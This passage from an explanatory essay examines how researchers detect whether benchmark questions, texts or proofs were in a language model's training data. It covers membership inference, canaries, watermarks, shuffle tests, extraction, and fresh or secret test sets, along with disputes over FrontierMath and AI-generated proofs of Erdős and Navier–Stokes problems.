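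Repetition made members easier to detect. For a 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half the dataset raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. Large developers often make only one pass through most of their pretraining text, although popular text appears many times in that data.

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues reported a more direct measurement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. Ai2 publishes the exact order of the last 50 billion tokens used to pretrain its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The researchers repeated that stage of training but swapped in 7,814 documents of their own, each chosen at random from a pair similar in source, length and difficulty. Ai2's own model was a near-perfect comparison because it had been trained on the same data in the same order, except for the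 swapped passages.

For the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, training on it raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The AUC was 0.767, higher than Hayes and colleagues found under ordinary conditions, but no outsider would have such a good comparison model. Even with this model, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate when it used one threshold for all documents. Without a comparison model, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.57.

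Some texts were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. It caught about 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. But they suggest that an auditor has a fair chance of detecting a benchmark question copied widely across the web, and a poor chance of detecting a proof that appeared in one set of lecture notes.

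After Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained. An auditor who can query only the finished chat model may therefore still find evidence of what it was pretrained on.

### Testing a whole benchmark at once

A claim about a benchmark score covers the whole benchmark, so an auditor can pool weak evidence from many questions. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. With a more realistic comparison model, the version of OLMo 2 that Ai2 released before the final stage, 87 pairs would be needed, which is fewer than the number of questions in many benchmarks.

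Partner questions are hard to find because they must closely resemble the published questions, and the model must not have trained on them. A benchmark's author could provide them by writing twice as many questions as needed and publishing a random half, but few benchmarks have such a reserve.

The test can be useless if the texts being compared are poorly matched. Papers from the repository arXiv that were in neither model's training data gained about 4% per token in the retrained model, nearly twice the gain from training on a paper itself. Presumably the thousands of inserted papers had made the model better at predicting scientific prose in general. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these papers with StackExchange posts that were also absent from the training data, the test wrongly indicated training on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials. An auditor who compared a mathematics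 benchmark with news articles could make the same mistake, and adding more questions would not correct it.

### What a flag and a clean result are worth

Even when a test's error rates are known, its results can mislead if few of the items were in the data. Suppose the training data contained 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and a test flags 10% of the questions that were in the data and 1% of those that were not. It would flag about one of the 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so only about one in eleven flags would be correct.

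A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its articles wants to prove that they were in the training data. It can test the articles most likely to have left a trace, and one convincing match may be enough. A novelty claim requires showing that material was absent, and a negative result from the same test is almost no evidence of that. Before the test, each question had a 1% chance of having been in the data. The test leaves about 989 questions unflagged, 9 of which were in the data, so the chance for an unflagged question is still 0.91%. If the test caught 95% of members, the chance would drop to about 0.05%, but detection rates in the experiments on single readings were far lower.

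It can be easier to establish that an example was absent from the training data for image classifiers than for language models. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, none of the 1% of images with the highest loss had been in the training data. The classifiers fitted their training images perfectly, so an image they got badly wrong could not have been one of them. Language models don't fit text that closely after one training pass, so a high loss on a document does not rule out that it was in the training data.

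A changed version of a text is even harder to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers into training data in LaTeX, the code mathematicians write in, and measured the effect on text taken from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect was only about a third as large, with a wide margin of error. Semantic duplicates, which can share almost no wording with the test item, probably have an even smaller effect, so these tests mostly miss them.

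### Why nobody knows the false positive rate for a commercial model

Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives because they controlled the training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a commercial model, so membership inference cannot prove what such a model trained on. The false positive rate depends on how the model would have behaved without the item in its training data. Finding that out would require retraining the model without the item, and outsiders have neither the data nor the budget.

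Researchers usually get around this by running their test on text that the model cannot have trained on, such as articles published after its data collection ended, and counting how often the test flags that text as training data. But newer articles also mention later events and different people, so a test may separate old text from new and appear to detect training. Zhang and colleagues call this difference a distribution shift. It is a serious problem in practice. Das and colleagues, whose work Banaei and colleagues cite, found that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several standard benchmarks.

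The problem is hard to avoid for closed models because outsiders don't know what they were trained on. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) devised a test that uses only the model's text output. They give the model the beginning of a document, have it write many continuations and measure how many runs of words match the original. On a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was at most 0.64. They acknowledge that the difference in dates may account for some of this result. They also found GPT-4o harder to test than older models, which improves privacy but makes auditing more difficult.

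Comparing text from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the shift. But the comparison only works for text from that short period, and the developer may have collected the source in question a year earlier.

Another idea is to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to unpublished versions of it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a flaw in this idea by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include Wikipedia and fan sites that mention him. Famous benchmark questions have the same problem if people discuss them online.

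Text or images that resemble a training item can also cause false positives. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) tested image models with images that were not in the training data but resembled training images the test had identified. The false positive rate on these was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They argue that a developer could discredit the test in court by showing the judge such images. This weakness matters less for a novelty claim, since training data that closely resembles a test question may also count against the claim. But the auditor would not know how close the resemblance was.

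Zhang and colleagues' argument against treating the tests as proof is convincing. The tests can still be useful, because an investigator needs less evidence to ask for access to the data than to convict the developer. Rezaei and Liu also see a role for the tests at the investigation stage.

### Canaries and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues propose planting something random in the data before anyone collects it, such as a random string called a canary. A benchmark's author could write 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to publish with the test questions, and keep the other 999 secret. Once a model comes out, an auditor measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

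If the model did not train on the published string, that string is no different to it from the others, and its rank is a matter of luck. The chance that it lands among the first *k* is at most *k*/|X|, where |X| is the number of strings on the list:

False positive rate ≤ k / |X|

An auditor who flags a model only when the published string comes first (*k* = 1) has a false positive rate of at most 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Accepting any of the first ten places raises the limit to 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data or process, because the probability comes from the author's random draw. The bound holds only if the draw was uniform and the choice of string did not affect anything else the model trained on. A meaningless string in the hidden code of a web page should meet the second condition, since hardly anyone will read or quote it.

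Canaries have to be in place in advance, so they cannot help with text that is already online. They are also better evidence that a text was in the training data than that it was not. A developer can protect a benchmark by deleting every document that contains its canary, but if someone has copied the questions to a forum without the string, the model can still train on them and show no sign of the canary. The same happens if a filter removes the string and leaves the questions. A model that was trained on the string only once may also not have learned it well enough for the test to detect it.

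Watermarks are harder to separate from the text. A test set's creator has a language model reword the questions with a slight preference for "green" words, which are selected from the vocabulary by a secret key. A model trained on the reworded questions picks up a slight preference for the same words. The auditor, who has the key, counts the green words in the model's output and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage containing 28 green words where ordinary writing would have about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

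They cite evidence that this works even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. A benchmark usually makes up far less of the pretraining text, so the method looks more promising for fine-tuning data, where a contractor's practice questions might make up several per cent.

### The order of the questions

Many benchmarks already contain something close to a canary, because their questions appear in an arbitrary order. A model that has never read the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The auditor joins the questions in the published order, gets the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, and does the same for *m* random shuffles. The p-value, which is the chance of so good a result if the model has not trained on the file,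 is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (m + 1)

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, *p* is 1/100. A faster version splits the file into blocks, compares each block's published order with the average of its shuffles and combines the differences. This can give very small p-values without billions of shuffles. Both versions need the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

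Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten planted test sets. Their detection method found all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ or lower for the faster version of the method, but missed all three that appeared once. In further experiments, reliable detection required about four copies.

The researchers tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, which they warn is borderline after so many tests. They also caution that failing to detect contamination is not direct evidence of its absence. However, the planted test sets let them estimate how many copies the test would have detected, and they conclude that the models were unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10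 times. This limit is more informative than a negative result alone, but the test could still miss a benchmark that appeared only once, such as in a single file that a contractor added to the fine-tuning data.

Many benchmarks are not in a truly arbitrary order. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to 7-billion-parameter models and reported that three of them had trained on four multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD. But XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph. If the file lists those questions together, a model may assign the published order a higher probability for that reason, even if it never trained on XQuAD.

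The test also detects only files that the developer used word for word and in the original order. It would miss the GPQA questions in Soofi S, for example, because they were paraphrases, and it would also miss a file whose questions were shuffled before training.

### Getting the model to recite

The best evidence that a text was in the training data is the model reproducing it, which researchers call extraction. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof under mild assumptions, because a model that had never encountered a long and unusual passage would be unlikely to write it by accident. They estimate the false positive rate as at most about |P|/|U|, where |P| is the number of prompts tried and |U| is the number of plausible outputs. If each token of a 50-token passage had just two plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible passages, and an auditor who tried 1,000 prompts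 would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of getting the right one by luck. The estimate is based on treating all plausible outputs as equally likely, which they are not, so it works best for text that is hard to guess.

Several studies reported that reinforcement learning made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, which seemed to show that the models could improve their reasoning with hardly any guidance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had memorized the test questions. They gave the models only the beginning of problems from MATH-500, a widely used benchmark, and had them generate the rest.

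One problem is to find how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1, of similar size, produced a different question. Given the first 60% of each problem, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, while Llama completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a set newer than both models.

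A model can complete some problems it has never seen because their endings are easy to guess. With 80% of each problem in the prompt, the same Qwen2.5 model completed 5 of 30 problems from a 2025 competition held after its release. So an auditor should give the model as little of the text as possible and run the same test on newer problems for comparison. The gap on MATH-500 is far too large for guessing to explain.

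The completions show that the benchmark's text was in the training data, but they don't measure how much of the score came from memory. To investigate this, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily and random ones did not, which supports their view that the earlier gains came from recalling MATH-500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported similar evidence about three commercial models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, and the projects' own fixes have always been online. For each bug, a model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix.

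OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt each of the three models about every task across 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so a judge model checked that its prompts did not reveal too much. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the original fix, including a condition about passwords that was not in the hint. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, returned details of the bug and the exact change to the rule for valid usernames.

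The evidence about Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The model named the right file and quoted a code comment word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment. The comment was therefore in the project's earlier code, which every model receives when it attempts the task. Quoting it shows that Opus had trained on the project, but not that it had seen the fix.

Another finding links memorization more directly to the benchmark score. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI judged them so difficult partly because the hidden tests required details missing from the task descriptions. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning included that parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it, information that appears in the project's release notes. A canary in the benchmark file would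 not have kept those notes out of the training data.

OpenAI gave examples but did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so the report doesn't show how much the scores were inflated. It stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning produced fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. Although OpenAI was testing its own model and two competitors' models, a third party could repeat the test, because it requires only the ability to query the models.

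Failure to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the text was not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 items that LiRA had ranked as most likely to be in the training data of one of their models, and 713 of them were. They estimated that even the easiest of these to extract would take an auditor about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

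## Testing on new or secret problems instead

An evaluator needs neither access to the training data nor a test for memorization if the test problems cannot have been in that data. A model cannot have memorized the answer to a problem that was written after the developer collected the data, or that its author has kept secret. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an AI Snake Oil newsletter article published shortly after GPT-4's release in March 2023, argued that only new or entirely private exams were sure to avoid contamination.

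Tests on new problems also measure what most people want to know. A company choosing a model for next year's work cares how well the model will handle problems that weren't in its training data. Searching that data would at best explain why an old score was too high.

### Problems newer than the training data

The evaluator takes problems from a source that has published them for years, such as a programming contest, and separates those published before the model's cutoff from those published after it. The cutoff is the date when the developer says data collection ended. The score on the newer problems estimates the model's skill, and a sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that memorization raised the score on the older ones.

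The best-known example involves GPT-4, whose training cutoff was September 2021, and programming contest problems from Codeforces. In 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten easy problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance of all ten successes falling in the older set would be 1 in 184,756. AI Snake Oil then reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the right contest, although it had no internet access.

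*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites the comparison as a case where a developer's claim was discredited. But according to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI's own Codeforces result used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. The comparison shows how much an evaluator would have overrated the model by testing it on old problems.

Models might also do worse on recent problems because those problems are harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. The researchers counted how often public code on GitHub mentioned each problem and controlled for its difficulty rating. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better on the more frequently mentioned problems, but only among those from before the models' training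 cutoff. If the pattern arose only because people posted more about easier problems, it should have appeared among later problems too.

An outsider has to trust the developer's stated training cutoff, which may not be strict. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Problems written after a model's release are safer, provided the developer doesn't update the model before the test.

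Such a test also goes out of date, because the next model's training data may include it. Benchmarks such as LiveBench therefore regularly add new questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that this costs money and makes progress hard to track, since a higher score in September than in March may only mean that September's questions were easier. Running the older model on the new questions would make the scores comparable, if the developer still offers that model.

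### Problems with unpublished answers

Mathematicians often prove results months before publishing them, and the First Proof project uses such results as test problems. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this first round as an informal experiment in which anyone could work on the problems for a week and the organisers did not grade the solutions. In the second batch, the organisers tested four systems themselves.

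The third batch was stricter still. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system got one attempt at each of ten problems, and about 30 referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several companies' models many times, solved nine problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

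This is strong evidence that the best systems can prove research-level statements without a published proof to copy. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao describes the problems as "genuinely novel mathematics". However, an unpublished proof can still rest on published ideas. The referees graded citations of earlier work separately and found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. In the other six, a reader can't rely on the text to show which steps came from existing papers.

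### New problems that resemble old ones

The author of a new problem may not know that published work already makes it easier to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Keeping the problem secret could not have prevented this, because the preprint was already public.

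The same difficulty affects whole categories of questions. AI Snake Oil observes that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's work, so a model trained on old exams may do well on a new one with fairly shallow reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries are a clear case of such shallow generalization, because training on some raised the score on the rest. An evaluator who wrote new mysteries in the same style would probably have found the same inflated score and mistaken it for skill. A fairer test would use different kinds of puzzle as well as new ones.

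### Sending secret problems to a developer

To test a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the problems there. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that the developer may then store the problems and train on them. Some services offer not to keep queries, but an outsider usually can't confirm that they don't.

The query reveals the question but not the answer, which limits the damage, though a developer could pay an expert to work out the answer. First Proof mostly avoids the problem by using each batch once and then publishing everything, including the systems' logs, which leaves the problems of little use for testing later models. Evaluators can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own machines. First Proof tested a self-hosted copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its third batch, so those questions did not have to pass through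 Moonshot's servers.

### The FrontierMath dispute

People can trust a secret test only as much as they trust the organisation that keeps it secret. When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and could not discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support.

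Early in 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that many of the contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch AI then described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which it would get only the problems.

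Replying to the LessWrong post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One contributor asked how anyone would check that. Another commenter noted that OpenAI could use the problems without training on them, by testing successive versions of a model and keeping whichever scored best. A search of the training data would not detect this, so an auditor would need the records of OpenAI's internal tests.

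Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the problems it was holding back.

Epoch has since published such comparisons. FrontierMath now has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder one, Tier 4. For the GPT-5.4 Pro test, Epoch AI gave these figures:

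| Part | What OpenAI had | What Epoch held back | Score on shared part | Score on held-back part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | All problems, 237 solutions | 53 solutions | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 problems with solutions | 20 problems with solutions | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had raised the scores, the model should have done better on the shared problems. It did better on them in the main set and worse in Tier 4, but Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, shows no advantage on the shared problems either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 held back.

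These comparisons are reassuring, but they could miss a fairly large effect. With only 53 problems held back in the main set, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the data don't rule out an advantage of 20 points. OpenAI also had the questions for those 53 problems, so only the answers were secret.

Outsiders depend on Epoch for the quality of the problems too. The scores in the table predate a June 2026 update in which Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch has made only 12 problems public, so outsiders could have checked very few of the rest. Under the original agreement, Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems, so a third party who wanted to search another company's training data for them would first need OpenAI's consent.

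### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

If contamination were the main reason benchmarks stop being informative, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for such a difference in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score too close together to tell apart. Their measure takes the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divides it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R. The saturation index is then

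S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On MATH-500, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The uncertainty was about 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to give strong evidence either way. Even if none of the four had saturated, there would be about a 7% chance of that happening if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole collection. The study also compared how saturated the benchmarks currently are, not how quickly they became saturated, although it took their age into account.

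The number of saturated benchmarks depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so the 500 questions in MATH-500 counted as about 22. With all 500, the uncertainty would be about 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which they class as low. When the full number of questions is used for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category, though the overall ranking stays much the same.

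The study did not measure contamination, and saturation is a poor guide to it. Scores bunch together near the top whether the leading models have all memorized the test or all learned the skill. If only one developer had trained on the test, its model would score above the others and the benchmark would look less saturated. The finding therefore doesn't show that private tests leak or that contamination of public ones is harmless.

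The study by Akhtar and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that secrecy alone keeps a test useful. They suggest that developers keep tuning their models to a familiar kind of test until the scores converge, even if no questions leak, though they say their data can't establish the cause. Regularly renewing the questions may not prevent this either. LiveBench, which is regularly renewed, had an index of 0.99 with the leading models scoring around 79%, so the models were hard to tell apart even though they were well short of mastering the test. A developer that announces a large lead over its rivals on such a benchmark may be reporting noise, regardless of what was in the training data.

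### Which claims new problems can settle

New problems work best for checking claims about benchmark scores. If a model does as well on new problems as on the published benchmark, and the two sets are equally hard, contamination can't have added much to its score. If it does worse, the evaluator has to rule out that the new problems are harder, for example by having people attempt both sets. Neither step requires the training data. Developers themselves may prefer a newer test, as when OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes several models could recite.

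Testing a model on new problems can show that it has a skill, but not whether it learned that skill without examples. If a translator wrote a thousand new Bengali sentences today, a perfect score on them would prove that PaLM can translate Bengali, but would reveal nothing about the 43,046 sentence pairs in its training data. Similarly, a test on newly written software with planted flaws could show that Claude Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities, but not that it learned to do so without examples. An evaluator could also invent a language after PaLM's release and see whether PaLM picks it up from a short grammar. Success would make it more believable that PaLM can learn languages from little material, but would not show how it had learned Bengali.

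Result claims are harder still to check this way, because a developer announces a particular proof and nobody can replace it with a fresh one. A good record on First Proof makes it more plausible that a model found a given proof by itself, but doesn't show that it did. Testing on unsolved problems is only a partial solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Fixing the problems and budget in advance prevents anyone from hiding failures, costs or human help. But Adamczewski and Bloom say that this doesn't deal with contamination, since a solution to a problem listed as open may already be in the literature.

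## Checking where a new proof or discovery came from

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them. He had listed the problems as "open" only because he knew of no solution. The announcement was wrong about who had found the proofs, but the proofs themselves were not in dispute. Weil deleted the post.

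AI has since solved Erdős problems that had no published solution. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes two cases from that spring. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem after Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave it only the problem statement, and OpenAI used AI to disprove Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture. According to AI Productivity, mathematicians who had exposed an earlier false claim by OpenAI reviewed the disproof and backed it.

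### What a proof checker can establish

Developers often publish a computer-checked version of a proof along with the readable one. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author assumes that *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and supplies *k* + *m* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*. A small program at Lean's core then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from theorems it has already checked. A proof that passes is correct if the formal statement matches the announced result and nobody added an extra axiom, which people still have to confirm.

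The file that Lean checks contains the number *k* + *m* but no record of how anyone thought of it, so a copied proof passes the same check as an original one.

To learn where a proof came from, an investigator has to find out whether anyone had already published the result or its main idea, or had worked out that idea without publishing it, in a draft, a talk or a private conversation. The investigator also has to find out whether the model had any of this material, either from training or through the tools it used while solving the problem.

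### Searching the literature

A literature search can show that a result is old, and it needs no access to the developer's data. The investigator has to search for each important step as well as the theorem itself, because the main idea may come from a paper about something else. They also have to ask specialists whether they recognise the steps. Language models can do much of this work. GPT-5 found ten existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, so a developer can have a model look for earlier versions of a proof before announcing it.

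OpenAI ran into this problem again in August 2026, when it announced ten mathematical results by GPT-6 Astra, then in development. It said in its press release that the mathematical problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists spent the following days reading the nearly 250-page paper, and Howlett reported two specialists' findings in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

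One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a box in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the paper presented it as original. He called this research misconduct. Another result showed that some groups (algebraic structures that often describe symmetries) are not "sofic", meaning that finite systems of permutations cannot approximate them closely. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI later corrected the press release.

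Both theorems appear to be new, so these complaints are about the methods and the missing credit. Miller alleges that someone at OpenAI meant to hide the earlier work, but the complaints don't show that. They also don't show that the model took the ideas from those papers, since it could have rediscovered them. But the papers had been public for years, so a large training set probably contained them or something based on them.

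Searches like this take time, and the number of results has grown quickly. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. If specialists needed days to trace the ideas in ten results, they would need far longer for the October release, even with AI help.

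### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Published ideas are at least possible to find. In September 2026, a dispute broke out over ideas that had existed only in private drafts. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* the effect of any outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official description accepts any of four answers, A to D. In C and D, blowup can happen, and a smooth outside force is allowed. When ν = 0, the equations become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

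On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published blowup results for the Euler equations and two related systems. They described their work as a personal collaboration. On 8 September, OpenAI published an unreleased model's proofs of answers C and D, with a Lean version.

| Equations | Blowup with a smooth outside force | Blowup without an outside force |
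|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | Neither team |

The general strategy was already in print. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster credited the two mathematicians with the basic idea. The dispute is about what else OpenAI's model may have had access to.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how its model reached a solution. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set their new model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of the model, called agents, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including all four official answers. After about 50 hours,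 nearly 100 agents had proved blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

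Buckmaster published an account with his results, and Willison (2026) quotes its central passages in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The pair had worked on the problem for almost a year with several AI models and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Throughout the project, they put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In calls with OpenAI on 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether the new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, "I did not get an answer." He also says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after receiving information about the pair's work.

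Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had used a smooth outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that route. This is weak evidence that OpenAI used the drafts, because the official problem allows such a force, OpenAI says it tried every version, and the model could have learned from the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts.

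OpenAI answered in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though this was unlikely. The denial is about looking up the drafts during the project, so it is consistent with the possibility that such data was used in earlier training.

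The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers involved, had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue, and OpenAI's announcement describes people redirecting agents and using Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the team couldn't have contributed much mathematics. Buckmaster and Bubeck may both be right, since the team could have managed the search without supplying the idea behind the proof.

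Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he meant a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof and never tried to deny the pair credit for their work. He apologised for asking Buckmaster on a call why he would ruin his career by going public. TNW could not verify either account of these private exchanges, and neither account would establish what the model was trained on.

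Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the rumour prompted the attempt. Willison suggests that merely knowing of an unpublished solution may now be enough for a company to spend millions of dollars finding one first. An investigation confined to training data would miss the rumour, which helped the company decide where to spend its money even though it didn't supply a proof.

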